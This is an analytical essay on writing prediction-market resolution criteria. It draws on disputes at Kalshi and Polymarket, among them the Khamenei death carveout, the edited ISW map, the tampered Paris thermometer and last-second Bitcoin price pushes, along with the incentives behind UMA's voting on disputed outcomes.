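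The votes were lopsided even though the press coverage pointed the other way. This was possible partly because the source clause could be read in two ways. Credible reporting could settle only whether the pictures were genuine, or it could also settle what to call the clothes. On the second reading, the clause still left open how many outlets make a consensus and whether a passing mention of "his suit" counts as a finding. The result in the first market was a third possible authority, though the rule didn't make earlier decisions binding.

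An author who wanted to ask about the clothes could have written: "A suit is a jacket and trousers of matching cloth, worn with a collared shirt. No tie is needed. The cut of the jacket does not matter." The NATO outfit meets this definition. An author who meant a conventional business suit could have replaced the last sentence with "Field jackets and jackets in a military style do not count", and added photographs of outfits that count and outfits that don't. A photograph of Zelensky at Pope Francis's funeral in April could have shown one that doesn't, since he wore a black field jacket that most traders agreed wasn't a suit.

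An author who preferred to let the press decide whether the outfit was a suit could have written: "Resolves yes if the BBC and Reuters each describe the outfit as a suit, in their own words, by 7 July." Based on The Defiant's reporting, that wording would have produced a yes. Either approach would have ended the argument but provided little information about peace. An author who wanted that information should have asked about a ceasefire.

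### An undefined verb: whether Cardi B performed

Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi and Polymarket each ran a market on who would perform at the halftime show, which the singer Bad Bunny headlined. Steptoe reports trading of more than $47.3 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the background, dancing and mouthing the lyrics among other entertainers. She had no microphone, played no instrument and did not audibly sing.

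Polymarket resolved its market yes, deciding that her live presence on stage counted as a performance under its rules. Kalshi's narrower definition excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", which seems to make the answer no. But Kalshi considered it unclear whether she had sung, so it used a clause that lets it settle a contract at its discretion when the rules don't resolve an ambiguity. It froze trading and paid the last traded price, $0.26 for each Yes contract and $0.74 for each No.

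Under Kalshi's settlement, someone who had bought Yes at 10 cents gained 16 cents per contract, and someone who had bought it at 60 cents lost 34. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes this as essentially a refund, but a refund would have returned what each trader paid. One Yes trader complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. The agency's chairman replied that the exchanges write their own rulebooks.

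Kalshi had defined the verb, so its case differs from the suit market. The definition turned on singing, and nobody watching a woman without a microphone move her lips in a loud stadium could tell whether she was singing. What the rule lacked was a default for a fact that viewers can't establish. For example:

"A person performs if and only if the live broadcast shows them singing or rapping into a microphone, or playing an instrument. Dancing, mouthing lyrics and appearing on stage do not count."

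Under this wording, Cardi B did not perform, whether or not she sang. An author who took Polymarket's broader view could count anyone who appears on stage as a featured guest, but would then have to define "featured guest". The question's author also needs to decide whether singers who mime into a live microphone count, since under the wording above they probably would only if the resolver treated miming as singing. Testing the rule on recordings of earlier halftime shows would turn up most such cases.

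### An exception that defeated the headline: Khamenei

Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" around 8 January 2026, with matching contracts for several deadlines. *Class Action Complaint* (Risch and Gliksman, 2026) quotes the trading page's summary, which said the March 1 contract would resolve yes "if Ali Khamenei leaves office before March 1, 2026". The rules also contained an exception, later called the death carveout. If a leader "leaves solely because they have died", Kalshi would settle both sides "based upon the last traded price (prior to the death)".

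On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed Khamenei. Kalshi paused trading at about 2:59 p.m. Eastern Time, closed the market at about 10:06 p.m., and applied the exception. *Class Action Complaint* (Golan, 2026), a second lawsuit, says that Yes contracts for the April deadline paid $0.29 each. Golan had bought 1,436 of them for about $575 and received $416.44. He would have received $1,436 if the market had resolved to Yes.

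Reports of the amount at stake differ because they measure different things. Risch and Gliksman report about $54 million in trading across all of Kalshi's deadlines. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* gives $21.7 million for "the contract", which probably means a single deadline. The $529 million in DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt* is for Polymarket's equivalent market. The $54 million is trading volume, which counts a contract again each time someone resells it. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets after ‘death carveout’* calls the case a $54 million lawsuit, but Yes holders say Kalshi owes them a different sum.

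Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the exception by saying that nobody should profit directly from a death and that American law bars regulated exchanges from running markets that settle on one. The Commodity Exchange Act does let the CFTC prohibit contracts involving assassination or war. But Kalshi's competitor Gemini also ran a CFTC-regulated market on whether Khamenei would remain Supreme Leader and settled it as no after he died, so it evidently read the law differently.

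Settling at the last price takes death out of the bet, at least in theory. Let a be the chance that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline, d the chance that he dies in office first, and P the price of a Yes contract. The contract pays $1 in the first case and P in the second, so if the price holds steady until the death,

P = a + dP, which gives P = a ÷ (1 − d).

The value of a Yes contract depends on the chance that the officeholder leaves alive, given that he doesn't die in office first. If he has a 5% chance of leaving alive and a 20% chance of dying in office, the contract is worth 6.25 cents. Someone who has read only the headline will add the two chances and think it is worth 25 cents.

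A simpler exception, under which death doesn't count as leaving, would not have this effect. Kalshi uses such a clause in other contracts, where a death in office resolves the contract to No and pays everyone who bet that the person would stay. The last-price rule rewards neither side only if the price doesn't move as the death approaches. When warships gather and traders who overlooked the exception buy Yes, the price rises, and anyone who bought Yes earlier gains from the growing danger to the leader's life.

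**The traders' reply.** Risch and Gliksman argue that death was the most foreseeable way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office, and perhaps the only realistic one with an American fleet nearby. In their view, Kalshi sold a bet on exactly the event it later refused to pay for. They also allege that Kalshi kept accepting trades and promoting the market while reports of the death circulated, and displayed a prominent warning only after the strikes had begun. Mansour disputes their central allegation, saying the exception was in the published rules from the start. Breen found it in the product certification that Kalshi had filed with the CFTC.

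The plaintiffs' own purchases suggest that at least some sellers had read the exception. Gliksman bought Yes contracts for the March deadline at about 6.4 cents at 2:51 p.m. on the day of the strikes, eight minutes before the pause. If everyone had thought that death counted, reports of Khamenei's death should have pushed the price far higher, unless hardly anyone believed them.

This makes it hard to correct problems afterward. A full payout would have taken money from No holders who had read the rule correctly. One of the No holders may have been Kalshi's subsidiary, Kalshi Trading, which trades on the platform and is a defendant in both lawsuits.

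**Reimbursements.** Kalshi spent its own money to reduce traders' losses. Its email to users on 28 February promised to refund all fees, pay the last fair price to anyone who had bought before the death, and refund the excess to anyone who had paid more than that price afterwards. Mansour went further on 1 March, saying that Kalshi had covered all net losses, so that "no trader ended net-negative". Some traders posted trade records that they said showed otherwise. A Kalshi employee told one of them that the reimbursements appeared as separate credits. Even a complete reimbursement would not have satisfied people who believed they had won, since it would have returned their stake without a profit.

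Kalshi's explanations of the price added to the confusion. Golan says the company told him both that his contracts had settled at 29 cents and that "the price at 1:14 AM was 2c for Yes". The 2-cent price may have been for contracts with the March deadline, which were much cheaper. Kalshi did not specify in its public rule how it would determine the time of death or choose the trade, so users could not check the settlement price.

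Both complaints allege breach of contract and inadequate disclosure. The consumer group Truth in Advertising lists both as pending.

On 2 March, Kalshi filed a change to Rule 6.3 of its rulebook. If the main subject of any contract dies before the contract expires, the rule now explicitly allows Kalshi to settle at the last price before the death. Kalshi may also halt trading when it reasonably believes that the person has died, that death is imminent, or that events that could cause it are under way. If the last price seems unfair, Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee may set another. Kalshi said the change put its existing practice in writing.

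The power to halt early addresses a complaint by the professional trader known as Domer, who said Kalshi should have paused the market sooner and reversed every trade made between the attack and the pause. But the amendment does little for someone who reads only the headline, because a general rule in an exchange's rulebook is even harder to find from the trading page than an exception in the contract's own terms.

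Four platforms asked almost the same question about Khamenei, and Breen's comparison shows how much the wording mattered:

| Platform | Wording | Effect of his death |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | "out as Supreme Leader", with the death exception | Pays both sides the last price before the death |
| Polymarket | "ceases to be" in office | Counts as yes |
| PredictIt | "resign from, be removed from, leave, or otherwise vacate" office | Counts as yes |
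| Gemini | Will he "remain" Supreme Leader? | Counts as no, so people who bet on his departure win |

Kalshi could have kept its policy and avoided most of the dispute with a different headline and a more exact exception:

"Will Khamenei resign or be removed from office while alive before 1 April 2026, Eastern Time? If he dies in office before then, every contract settles at the price of the last trade before the start of the attack or illness that killed him. If Kalshi cannot establish that time, it uses the last trade before Reuters or the Associated Press first reported his death."

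The question clearly excludes death. Using the start of the attack also keeps news of the strikes from affecting the price, though it doesn't exclude the effect of rumours of war in the weeks before. The wording doesn't explicitly cover a leader whose opponents depose him and kill him an hour later. "Alive" suggests that this counts as a removal, and the author should say so. Kalshi's original "solely because they have died" suggests the same but is harder to apply, because a resolver would have to decide whether the leader lost office through the coup or his death.

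### When the event and the news of it fall on different dates

Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy, a company known for its large Bitcoin holdings, would sell Bitcoin by 31 May 2026. It settled the market as "no", although Strategy had sold Bitcoin within the window and disclosed the sale later.

This was a false no if the author wanted to know what the company would do, but it was correct if they wanted to know what the public would learn by the end of May. Most people would take the words "sell by 31 May" in a headline to mean the first. But a resolver working on 1 June has only the disclosures made so far and can't tell an undisclosed sale from no sale.

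Polymarket had a similar problem with its market on whether Khamenei would be out by 28 February, which relied on a consensus of credible reporting. He died that day, but traders disagreed about whether the reports had become a consensus before the deadline. The rule set a deadline for the event but did not specify whether the consensus also had to form by then.

The Zelensky rule was clearer than either of these because it required the pictures to be taken and released inside the window. Kalshi goes further in its terms for people leaving a job. A contract can specify the date of the announcement, when the person submits their resignation, when it takes effect, or when they actually leave. If the contract doesn't specify one, the effective date applies. With a default like this, an author doesn't have to remember the problem every time.

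For a company's private transactions, the simplest remedy is to set two dates:

"This question resolves yes if Strategy sells any Bitcoin before the end of 31 May 2026, Eastern Time, and a company filing or announcement published by 31 August 2026 shows that it did. Purchases do not cancel a sale. Trading closes on 31 May. If no such disclosure appears by 31 August, the question resolves no."

This would have given a yes if the disclosure came before the end of August. The second date should follow the company's reporting schedule, with some time to spare. Waiting keeps traders' money locked up for another three months, or until the company discloses a sale. Closing the market on 31 May stops company staff who already know about a sale from trading on it during the wait, although they could still have traded before then. An author who can't accept the delay can instead ask whether the company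 will disclose a sale by 31 May, and put "disclose" in the headline.

### Headlines that promise something else

In all four markets, the headline led people to expect something the rule did not provide. "Suit" made people think of the clothes, but the rule relied on press reports and the voters relied on an earlier decision. "Perform" suggested to many that a star dancing in the show would count. "Out as Supreme Leader" seemed to include a leader who had died, and "sell by 31 May" seemed to include a sale that nobody had heard about yet.

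Platforms can fairly tell a trader who lost money that the rules were there to read, but people who aren't trading see the headline too. During the strikes, Kalshi's account on X announced that the odds of Khamenei being "out as Supreme Leader" had surged to 68%. Anyone who took that as the chance that he would soon be gone, by any means, was mistaken, because the price was for a different event.

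Kalshi conceded in its email that many users "did not have a full understanding of the rules", and Mansour promised to display death exceptions more prominently. Solflare's *Donald Trump out as President?* shows a market with the whole exception printed directly below the main rule. That is an improvement, but the title, which is the part people repeat, has the same form as the Khamenei market's.

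An exception belongs in the headline when it covers a large share of the cases that would otherwise make the headline true. With the illustrative chances used above, 5% for leaving alive and 20% for dying in office, the death exception removes four fifths of the probability that Khamenei would be "out". The alphabetical tie-break for cabinet members affects almost no cases and can stay in the small print. An author can check this easily by showing a few people the headline alone, describing each borderline case, and asking whether it should count. If most of them disagree with the rule, either the headline or the rule has to change before trading opens.

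## Choosing sources and events that participants cannot alter

A criterion that names a single resolution source leaves traders little to argue about. It also tells everyone which record decides who gets paid, and a person who can change that record can win without changing anything else. The problem is the same whether the record is a thermometer reading, a leaderboard that settles a forecast about AI, or an answer key that a model can reach during a test. Before naming a source, an author can ask four things, in this order:

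1. Who can change the record, or the thing it records? The list includes the publisher's staff and anyone who can get at its instruments.
2. What would changing it cost them, compared with what they could win?
3. How soon would someone notice, and would the market have paid by then?
4. If the publisher corrects the record, which version counts?

### An edited map: Myrnohrad

In November 2025, Russian forces were advancing on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. Polymarket ran markets on whether they would capture it, and settled them with a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. The trade-tracking site Struct reproduces the rule for the market with a 21 November deadline. The rule named the intersection of two streets, and the market would resolve yes if "any part of the intersection is shaded red" on ISW's map. The yes would stand even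 if Russia later lost the intersection. If the map became unavailable, the resolver could turn to a second map, DeepStateMap, and then to credible reporting. A closing note excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map".

This rule is better drafted than the one about Zelensky's suit because it defines the event, names two fallbacks and provides for mistakes. Yet a market with a 15 November deadline, presumably on the same terms, paid out on an advance that had not happened. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map to show Russian control, the market resolved, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

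Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and that a few who had bet on Russia stood to make up to 33,000%. A 33,000% profit means paying about 0.3 cents for a contract worth $1. ISW later removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and one unnamed source said the researcher had lost his job. The article does not show that he had bet on the market.

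The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) calls the edit unauthorised and dates it to the night of 15–16 November, Eastern Time. Staff removed it before the next day's work began. 404 Media dates the edit almost a day earlier, just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. On either account, ISW corrected the map quickly for a think tank, but only after a market had paid out.

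The note about errors did not help, because a resolver who looks at a map once can't tell an error from an advance. The fallback applied only if the map was unavailable, so it did not cover an error in the map.

ISW now puts a notice on the map while its staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final. Only the final version is its official assessment for that day. A market author could use that notice:

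"Resolves yes if ISW's final map for 15 November shades any part of the junction red, and ISW has not withdrawn that shading as a mistake by the end of 18 November."

The three extra days matter as much as the word "final", because an employee could still make a false edit just before the map is marked final. But ISW has no duty to keep publishing the notices for traders, and it told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting.

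### A heated thermometer: Paris

Polymarket also ran markets on the highest temperature in Paris each day, and settled them using an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded there rose sharply and fell just as quickly. Neighbouring stations recorded no such changes, according to a meteorologist in DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. He said that someone holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees and leave no obvious trace.

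One account bet $735 that the temperature on 6 April would reach 21°C and won nearly $14,000. Another turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22°C on 15 April. The trader with the largest reported win on 15 April staked $119, about 20 times their usual bet, and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

The French weather service, Météo-France, examined the instrument and its data and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with a data processing system. NPR reported in April that the police were still investigating, and did not report that any of the winning traders had touched the sensor. Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget. The sensor there may be harder to reach, but the market still depends on one thermometer.

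The $119 bet shows that a tamperer doesn't need to be confident of success. If the $21,398 was profit, as NPR says, the trader held about 21,500 contracts, bought at roughly 0.55 cents each. At that price, someone with a 0.55% chance of success would break even on the stake, on average.

The stake is only part of the cost. Let N be the number of contracts, P the price of each, p the chance that the tampering produces the desired outcome, and C all the other costs, including the expected punishment. Tampering pays if

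N(p − P) > C.

With an 80% chance of success, the left side is about $17,100. If a tamperer has a 10% chance of conviction, the punishment must be worse than losing $171,000 to outweigh the expected gain. Under the same formula, unlikely outcomes are the most tempting to fake because their contracts are the cheapest.

Long before Polymarket, in the 1920s, gamblers offered American weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures, as the historian Jamie Pietruska recounts in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. Others altered the figures as messenger boys carried them to newspaper offices, and the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures on it. An author checking a source should therefore trace the whole route from the event to the published number, since someone may be able to alter the readings on a website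 even if the instrument is secure.

### A pushed price: five-minute Bitcoin

A trader can manipulate what a source measures without tampering with the source itself. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied what happened next on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

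The contract already had a defence against a single bad price, because it settled on a figure from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Several data firms each compute an average weighted by trading volume, independent operators take the median of those averages, and the network takes the median across operators. But traders buy Bitcoin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, so pushing up the price on Binance soon raises it on other exchanges, and the median rises too. Binance's price was typically about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from Chainlink's.

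A small push can be enough to change the outcome, because Bitcoin typically moves only 6.6 basis points in five minutes. Dai and colleagues compared the last ten seconds of each five-minute window with the rest of it, before and after the contract launched. Net order flow, the size of the gap between buying and selling, rose by about 50% in those ten seconds after the launch. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where Polymarket's price was still close to even. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price move reversed within ten seconds, which would not be expected if news had caused the move.

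They then selected the tenth of windows with the largest final burst relative to the window's usual flow, 1,613 in all. A side that Polymarket gave at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when one of these bursts went against it.

Because Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, Dai and colleagues could also work out who gained. They labelled an account a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the burst windows and made at least $2,000 across all of them. The 821 accounts that met both criteria made $8.2 million in the burst windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Those gains are to be expected, since the accounts were selected partly for their profits. It is more informative that the same accounts roughly broke even in the other 14,460 windows.

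Dai and colleagues argue against the explanation that dealers who had sold contracts were buying Bitcoin to hedge, not to move the price. A nearly decided contract leaves a dealer almost nothing to hedge, yet the bursts of buying reversed the expected outcome of many such contracts. A dealer who was hedging would also have bought gradually as the exposure grew, not all at once at the end.

The best evidence comes from Polymarket's change to the settlement rule in August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. From 14 August, Polymarket used the average price over a full minute. In the 79 days before the change began, the same selection rule picked out 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in burst windows. Over an equally long period afterwards, those accounts made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because the accounts had been selected for past success. But the bursts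 also largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer overturned results.

Settling on an average price makes manipulation harder than settling on a single final reading. Suppose a trader has bet that Bitcoin will end above its starting price, and it has spent the last minute 3 basis points below. If a single final reading decides, the trader can win by pushing the price up just over 3 basis points at the last moment. Under a 60-second average, a ten-second push affects only a sixth of the window, so it must exceed 18 basis points. The trader could instead hold the price up by just over 3 basis points for the whole minute, but would have to keep buying from everyone who wants to sell at the raised price, and to start before knowing whether the push will matter. Dai and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of manipulation rises roughly in proportion to the length of the averaging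 window.

**Why a longer contract helps.** Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same source, but final order flow rose by only about 7% at settlement, and the price did not reverse. Dai and colleagues explain this with a model in which orders arrive one at a time. Some come from traders who know which way the price should go, and the rest are random. With an even number of orders, a push can decide the result only if buys and sells have exactly cancelled out. If informed traders place 30% of orders, they cancel out 46% of the time after two orders, 15% after ten and about 1% after fifty.

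In the same model, the possibility of manipulation can cost people money even if they never deal with a manipulator. Bitcoin dealers can't tell a genuine late purchase from one meant to push up the price, so they raise their prices less after either. A price that has fallen is therefore less likely to recover in time. In one worked example, a contract that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time.

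### Events that one person controls

Soulja Boy's tweet count was accurate, because he really had deleted the tweets. The question writer could have kept deletions from changing the count by including every tweet posted during the week, even those Soulja Boy later deleted. He could still have raised the count by posting more, which is also easy.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, did something similar without being paid. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words people would say during the company's earnings call on 30 October 2025. Armstrong told listeners he had been distracted by following the market, as DL News reports, and ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the words were part of an $84,000 betting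 market.

A better source wouldn't have helped, since any accurate transcript would include the five words. A ban on trading by insiders wouldn't have helped either, because Armstrong could decide who won without placing a bet. The rule could have excluded words that a speaker recites because of the market, but a resolver would then have to judge the speaker's motives.

Many useful questions depend on one person or company. Strategy controlled whether it would sell Bitcoin, but a large sale has consequences for the company that could easily outweigh the winnings from a bet, whereas saying "Web3" has no such consequences. A question writer who wants to know what Coinbase is working on could ask about revenue from a named service in its audited accounts, which executives can't change by reading out a list. They could instead ask how many of ten named companies will mention the service, so that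 no single speaker decides the answer. The revenue question takes longer to resolve, and the question about mentions provides less information about Coinbase.

### A source that stays silent

The North Korean missile contract failed although nobody tampered with anything. North Korea fired seven missiles on 4 July 2006. According to a trader's letter to National Review, the Department of Defense, the contract's only source, said they had landed in the Sea of Japan. The department did not say that any had left North Korea's airspace, which ended 12 nautical miles from the coast.

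The trader reported that Stephen Hadley, the president's national security adviser, had said as much in an on-the-record briefing, but Hadley did not speak for the named source. The exchange's statement of 17 July appears in skirchner's blog post *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch* (2006). The exchange had asked the Department for confirmation, received none, and would not accept third-party confirmations that it could not verify.

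When the trader wrote, the contract had last traded at 33.5 on a scale of 100, although everyone knew about the launch by then.

In a comment on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *A Predictions Markets Mess* (2006), one reader blamed the practice of naming a source in advance, and thought the exchange should use any information it saw fit. That would have produced a yes, but only by giving the resolver wide discretion. A ranked list of sources gives the resolver much less:

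"The question resolves according to whether the US Department of Defense confirms or denies that a missile left North Korean airspace in July. If it has done neither by 14 August, the question resolves according to an on-the-record statement from the White House or, if there is none, from Japan's defence ministry. If none of the three has confirmed or denied it by 31 August, the question resolves no."

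Hadley's briefing would probably have been enough under this wording. The condition for moving to the next source on the list is as important as the list itself. The Myrnohrad rule had two fallbacks, but the resolver could use them only if the map disappeared. An author should also let the resolver use a fallback when a source is still publishing but doesn't cover the question, or when its reading looks wrong.

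### What each defence gives up

| Defence | What a manipulator then has to do | What the author gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Median of several instruments | Alter more than half of them | A simple question about one place; there are also more records that can go missing |
| Average over time | Push harder or for longer | Sensitivity to real changes near the end |
| Final reading, not a live one | Get the change past the publisher's own checks | Speed, and independence from the publisher's procedures |
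| Fallback source | Alter the first source without triggering the switch, or alter both | Certainty about which source will decide |
| Limit on stakes | Use several accounts, or settle for less | Trading volume, and some of the reward for good forecasts |

The median of three stations' readings is the obvious choice for the Paris market. However much someone heated one sensor, the median would have stayed between the other two readings. A median also protects against accidental faults. If each station independently gives a wrong reading on 1% of days, two or more will be wrong on only about 0.03% of days. The stations should be in places that one person can't easily visit in an evening, but close enough together that their median still represents the temperature in Paris.

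Averaging suits quantities that move continuously, such as prices. It does little to protect a daily maximum, which a few minutes of hot air can set, unless the question writer averages the readings before taking the maximum. Averaging also changes the question. In the five-minute Bitcoin contract, the final average covers the last minute, so a genuine jump six seconds before the end moves it by only a tenth of the jump's size.

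If a fallback source is more favourable to one side, that side gains by making the first source unavailable or casting doubt on it. Sources also disagree for honest reasons. Responsible Statecraft reports that traders were suspicious of an ISW map that showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk on 29 October 2025, when two competing maps did not. The front line was hard to locate, so a rule that changed source at every disagreement would have done so often. The criteria can instead delay the payout when sources disagree, and change source only if the first source's publisher withdraws the reading or fails to explain it by a fixed date.

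The formula for the Paris bet also gives a rough limit on stakes. Tampering is not worthwhile when the number of contracts, N, is below C ÷ (p − P). If a tamperer with an 80% chance of success would want at least $5,000 for the trouble and the risk of punishment, the limit is about 6,300 contracts at the price of the $119 bet. A limit on each account may not work, because one person can open several. Dai and colleagues counted 243,155 accounts in the Bitcoin contract and could not tell which shared an owner. A single limit across all markets that rely on the same source is safer, since one false edit to a map can settle all of them.

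These defences work better together. For Paris, an author could write:

"The result is the median of the highest temperatures at three named stations, as the weather service's records show them seven days later. If the service has marked a station's reading as suspect or has not published one, the next station on this list replaces it."

### What American law requires

American law requires exchanges to make some of these checks. Under Core Principle 3 of the Commodity Exchange Act, a registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Core Principle 4 requires the exchange to be able to prevent manipulation and disruption of settlement through surveillance and enforcement, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains.

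An exchange can certify its own contracts or ask the CFTC to approve them. Either way, it has to give the CFTC's staff a detailed analysis of how the contract settles and how well it resists manipulation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. The four questions at the start of this section would make a reasonable outline for that analysis.

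In a 2026 advisory, the CFTC's staff applied the standard to event contracts and identified events that one or a few people control as especially open to manipulation, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. Coinbase's earnings call is such an event. In its March guidance, the agency urged exchanges to consult it before listing contracts on these events. Unchained's *CFTC Proposes Its First Formal Prediction Markets Rule* gives bets on a particular athlete's injuries as an example of such contracts.

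The rule that the CFTC proposed in June 2026 deals mainly with which subjects are unfit for betting. The existing Rule 40.11 bans five kinds of event contract outright (Cahill, 2026). The proposal would replace the ban with a list of factors for deciding whether a contract is contrary to the public interest, and would define "gaming" and what it means for a contract to "involve" an activity (CFTC, 2026). The agency would apply the factors to one contract at a time, in a 90-day review.

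Manipulation is still indirectly relevant to the proposal. The law firm Manatt, in *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets*, reads the proposal as favouring broad, measurable outcomes, such as which film wins Best Picture, partly because they are harder to manipulate. By October, ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026) was reporting on a CFTC rule and proposal, while several states and the National Football League were urging the Supreme Court to review sports contracts.

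None of this covered the Paris thermometer market, which Polymarket ran on its overseas exchange. The CFTC does not regulate that exchange, and Americans can reach it only by disguising their location.

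## Settling disputed cases and changing the rules

Even a careful criterion with a sound source will eventually leave a case unsettled. The author can let a crowd of voters, the platform or a named panel rule on such cases, or provide for cancelling the question. The author should choose before anyone knows which side the choice will favour.

### How a Polymarket dispute reaches a vote

On its international exchange, Polymarket settles most questions through UMA, the protocol whose token holders voted on Zelensky's suit. There are up to four steps:

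1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. They lose the bond if the proposal is wrong or premature.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. After a dispute, someone makes a second proposal, and a new challenge period begins.
4. If someone disputes that proposal too, token holders debate the evidence on Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote, which takes about another 48 hours.

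A disputed market takes a total of four to six days to resolve. UMA voted in August 2025 to restrict proposals to approved addresses, although Polymarket's documentation says that anyone can make one. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses, including employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. Managers can change the bond and the challenge period for an individual market, according to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026).

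Shepstone (2026) reports in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* that about 98.5% of markets never reach a vote. But token holders settled 230 contracts by vote in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*.

The bond discourages careless disputes, but it also discourages traders with small positions from disputing at all. Suppose a trader would receive $500 more if a dispute succeeded and would lose the $750 bond if it failed. Leaving aside any reward for winning the dispute, the trader needs a 60% chance of success to break even. A trader with $50 at stake would need about 94%.

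### Paying voters to agree

Voters must stake their tokens by locking them into the system. They submit encrypted votes during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a result needs at least 5 million tokens cast in total and 65% of all staked tokens cast for the same answer. Otherwise, the question moves to another round.

Anyone who votes for a losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake, and the voters on the winning side share the proceeds. UMA's *Voting* calls the winners "accurate", but the protocol measures accuracy only by the vote. OpenZeppelin (2022), which audited the system, described the penalty as a transfer from minority voters and absentees to majority voters.

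If the losing side holds a share w of the stake, each winner gains 0.1% × w ÷ (1 − w) of their own stake. Suppose a voter with 10,000 tokens believes the right answer is no, but thinks there is an 80% chance that most others will vote yes. If the losing side holds 10% of the stake either way, a winning vote earns about 1.1 tokens and a losing vote costs 10. The expected loss is 7.8 tokens for voting no and 1.1 for voting yes. The voter's opinion of what happened affects the payoff only if it helps predict how others will vote.

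This works well for questions such as who won a football match, because everyone expects everyone else to report the score, but less well when the wording is unclear, and unclear cases are the most likely to reach a vote. Voters can guess what the majority will do from the Discord debate, the market price, Polymarket's statements and the results of similar disputes. This weakens the argument in UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* that secret ballots solve the problem because people who can't see other votes have to rely on their own judgement.

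The penalty is also too small to deter a large holder with a bet on the outcome. Someone with $100,000 staked loses $100 by voting with the minority. If they would earn $5,000 on Polymarket from a yes result, voting yes is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of that result by more than about two percentage points. But the penalties add up over many votes, and a person who missed 230 votes, the number of contracts settled in April, would lose about a fifth of their stake. These losses give people a reason to vote even on questions they have no interest in, and copying the expected majority takes less work than studying the evidence.

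A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. It found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet on the answer.

### The Iran peace deal

A dispute in June 2026 involved both these incentives and an ambiguous rule. Polymarket had opened markets with several deadlines on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal". To count, an agreement had to state that hostilities had ended or would "permanently cease". According to The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026), the rule also required either a signed treaty or definitive public confirmation from both governments. Temporary ceasefires and statements of progress did not count.

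On 13 June, two days before one of the deadlines, Pakistan's prime minister announced a deal that included the "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts". President Trump wrote on 14 June that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two sides had finalised a memorandum, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Details that emerged on 15 June described a 60-day arrangement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz while the two governments kept negotiating. The formal signing followed on 17 June.

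Traders who had bet on yes pointed to the word "permanent" in the memorandum and to the two governments' statements. Those who had bet on no pointed to the memorandum's promise of a final agreement within 60 days, and argued that an agreement awaiting signature was not yet definitive. On the day of the signing, Trump called it a memorandum and said that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

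The market resolved "yes", with more than 99% of the voting power in favour while the count was under way. That margin is weak evidence of how clear the case was. The wording supported a reasonable case for "yes", since a deal can end a war for good and leave other matters to later talks, but the 60-day terms also supported a reasonable case for "no". The attacks that CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reported in early July don't show which answer was right, because the question was about reaching an agreement, and permanent agreements can collapse.

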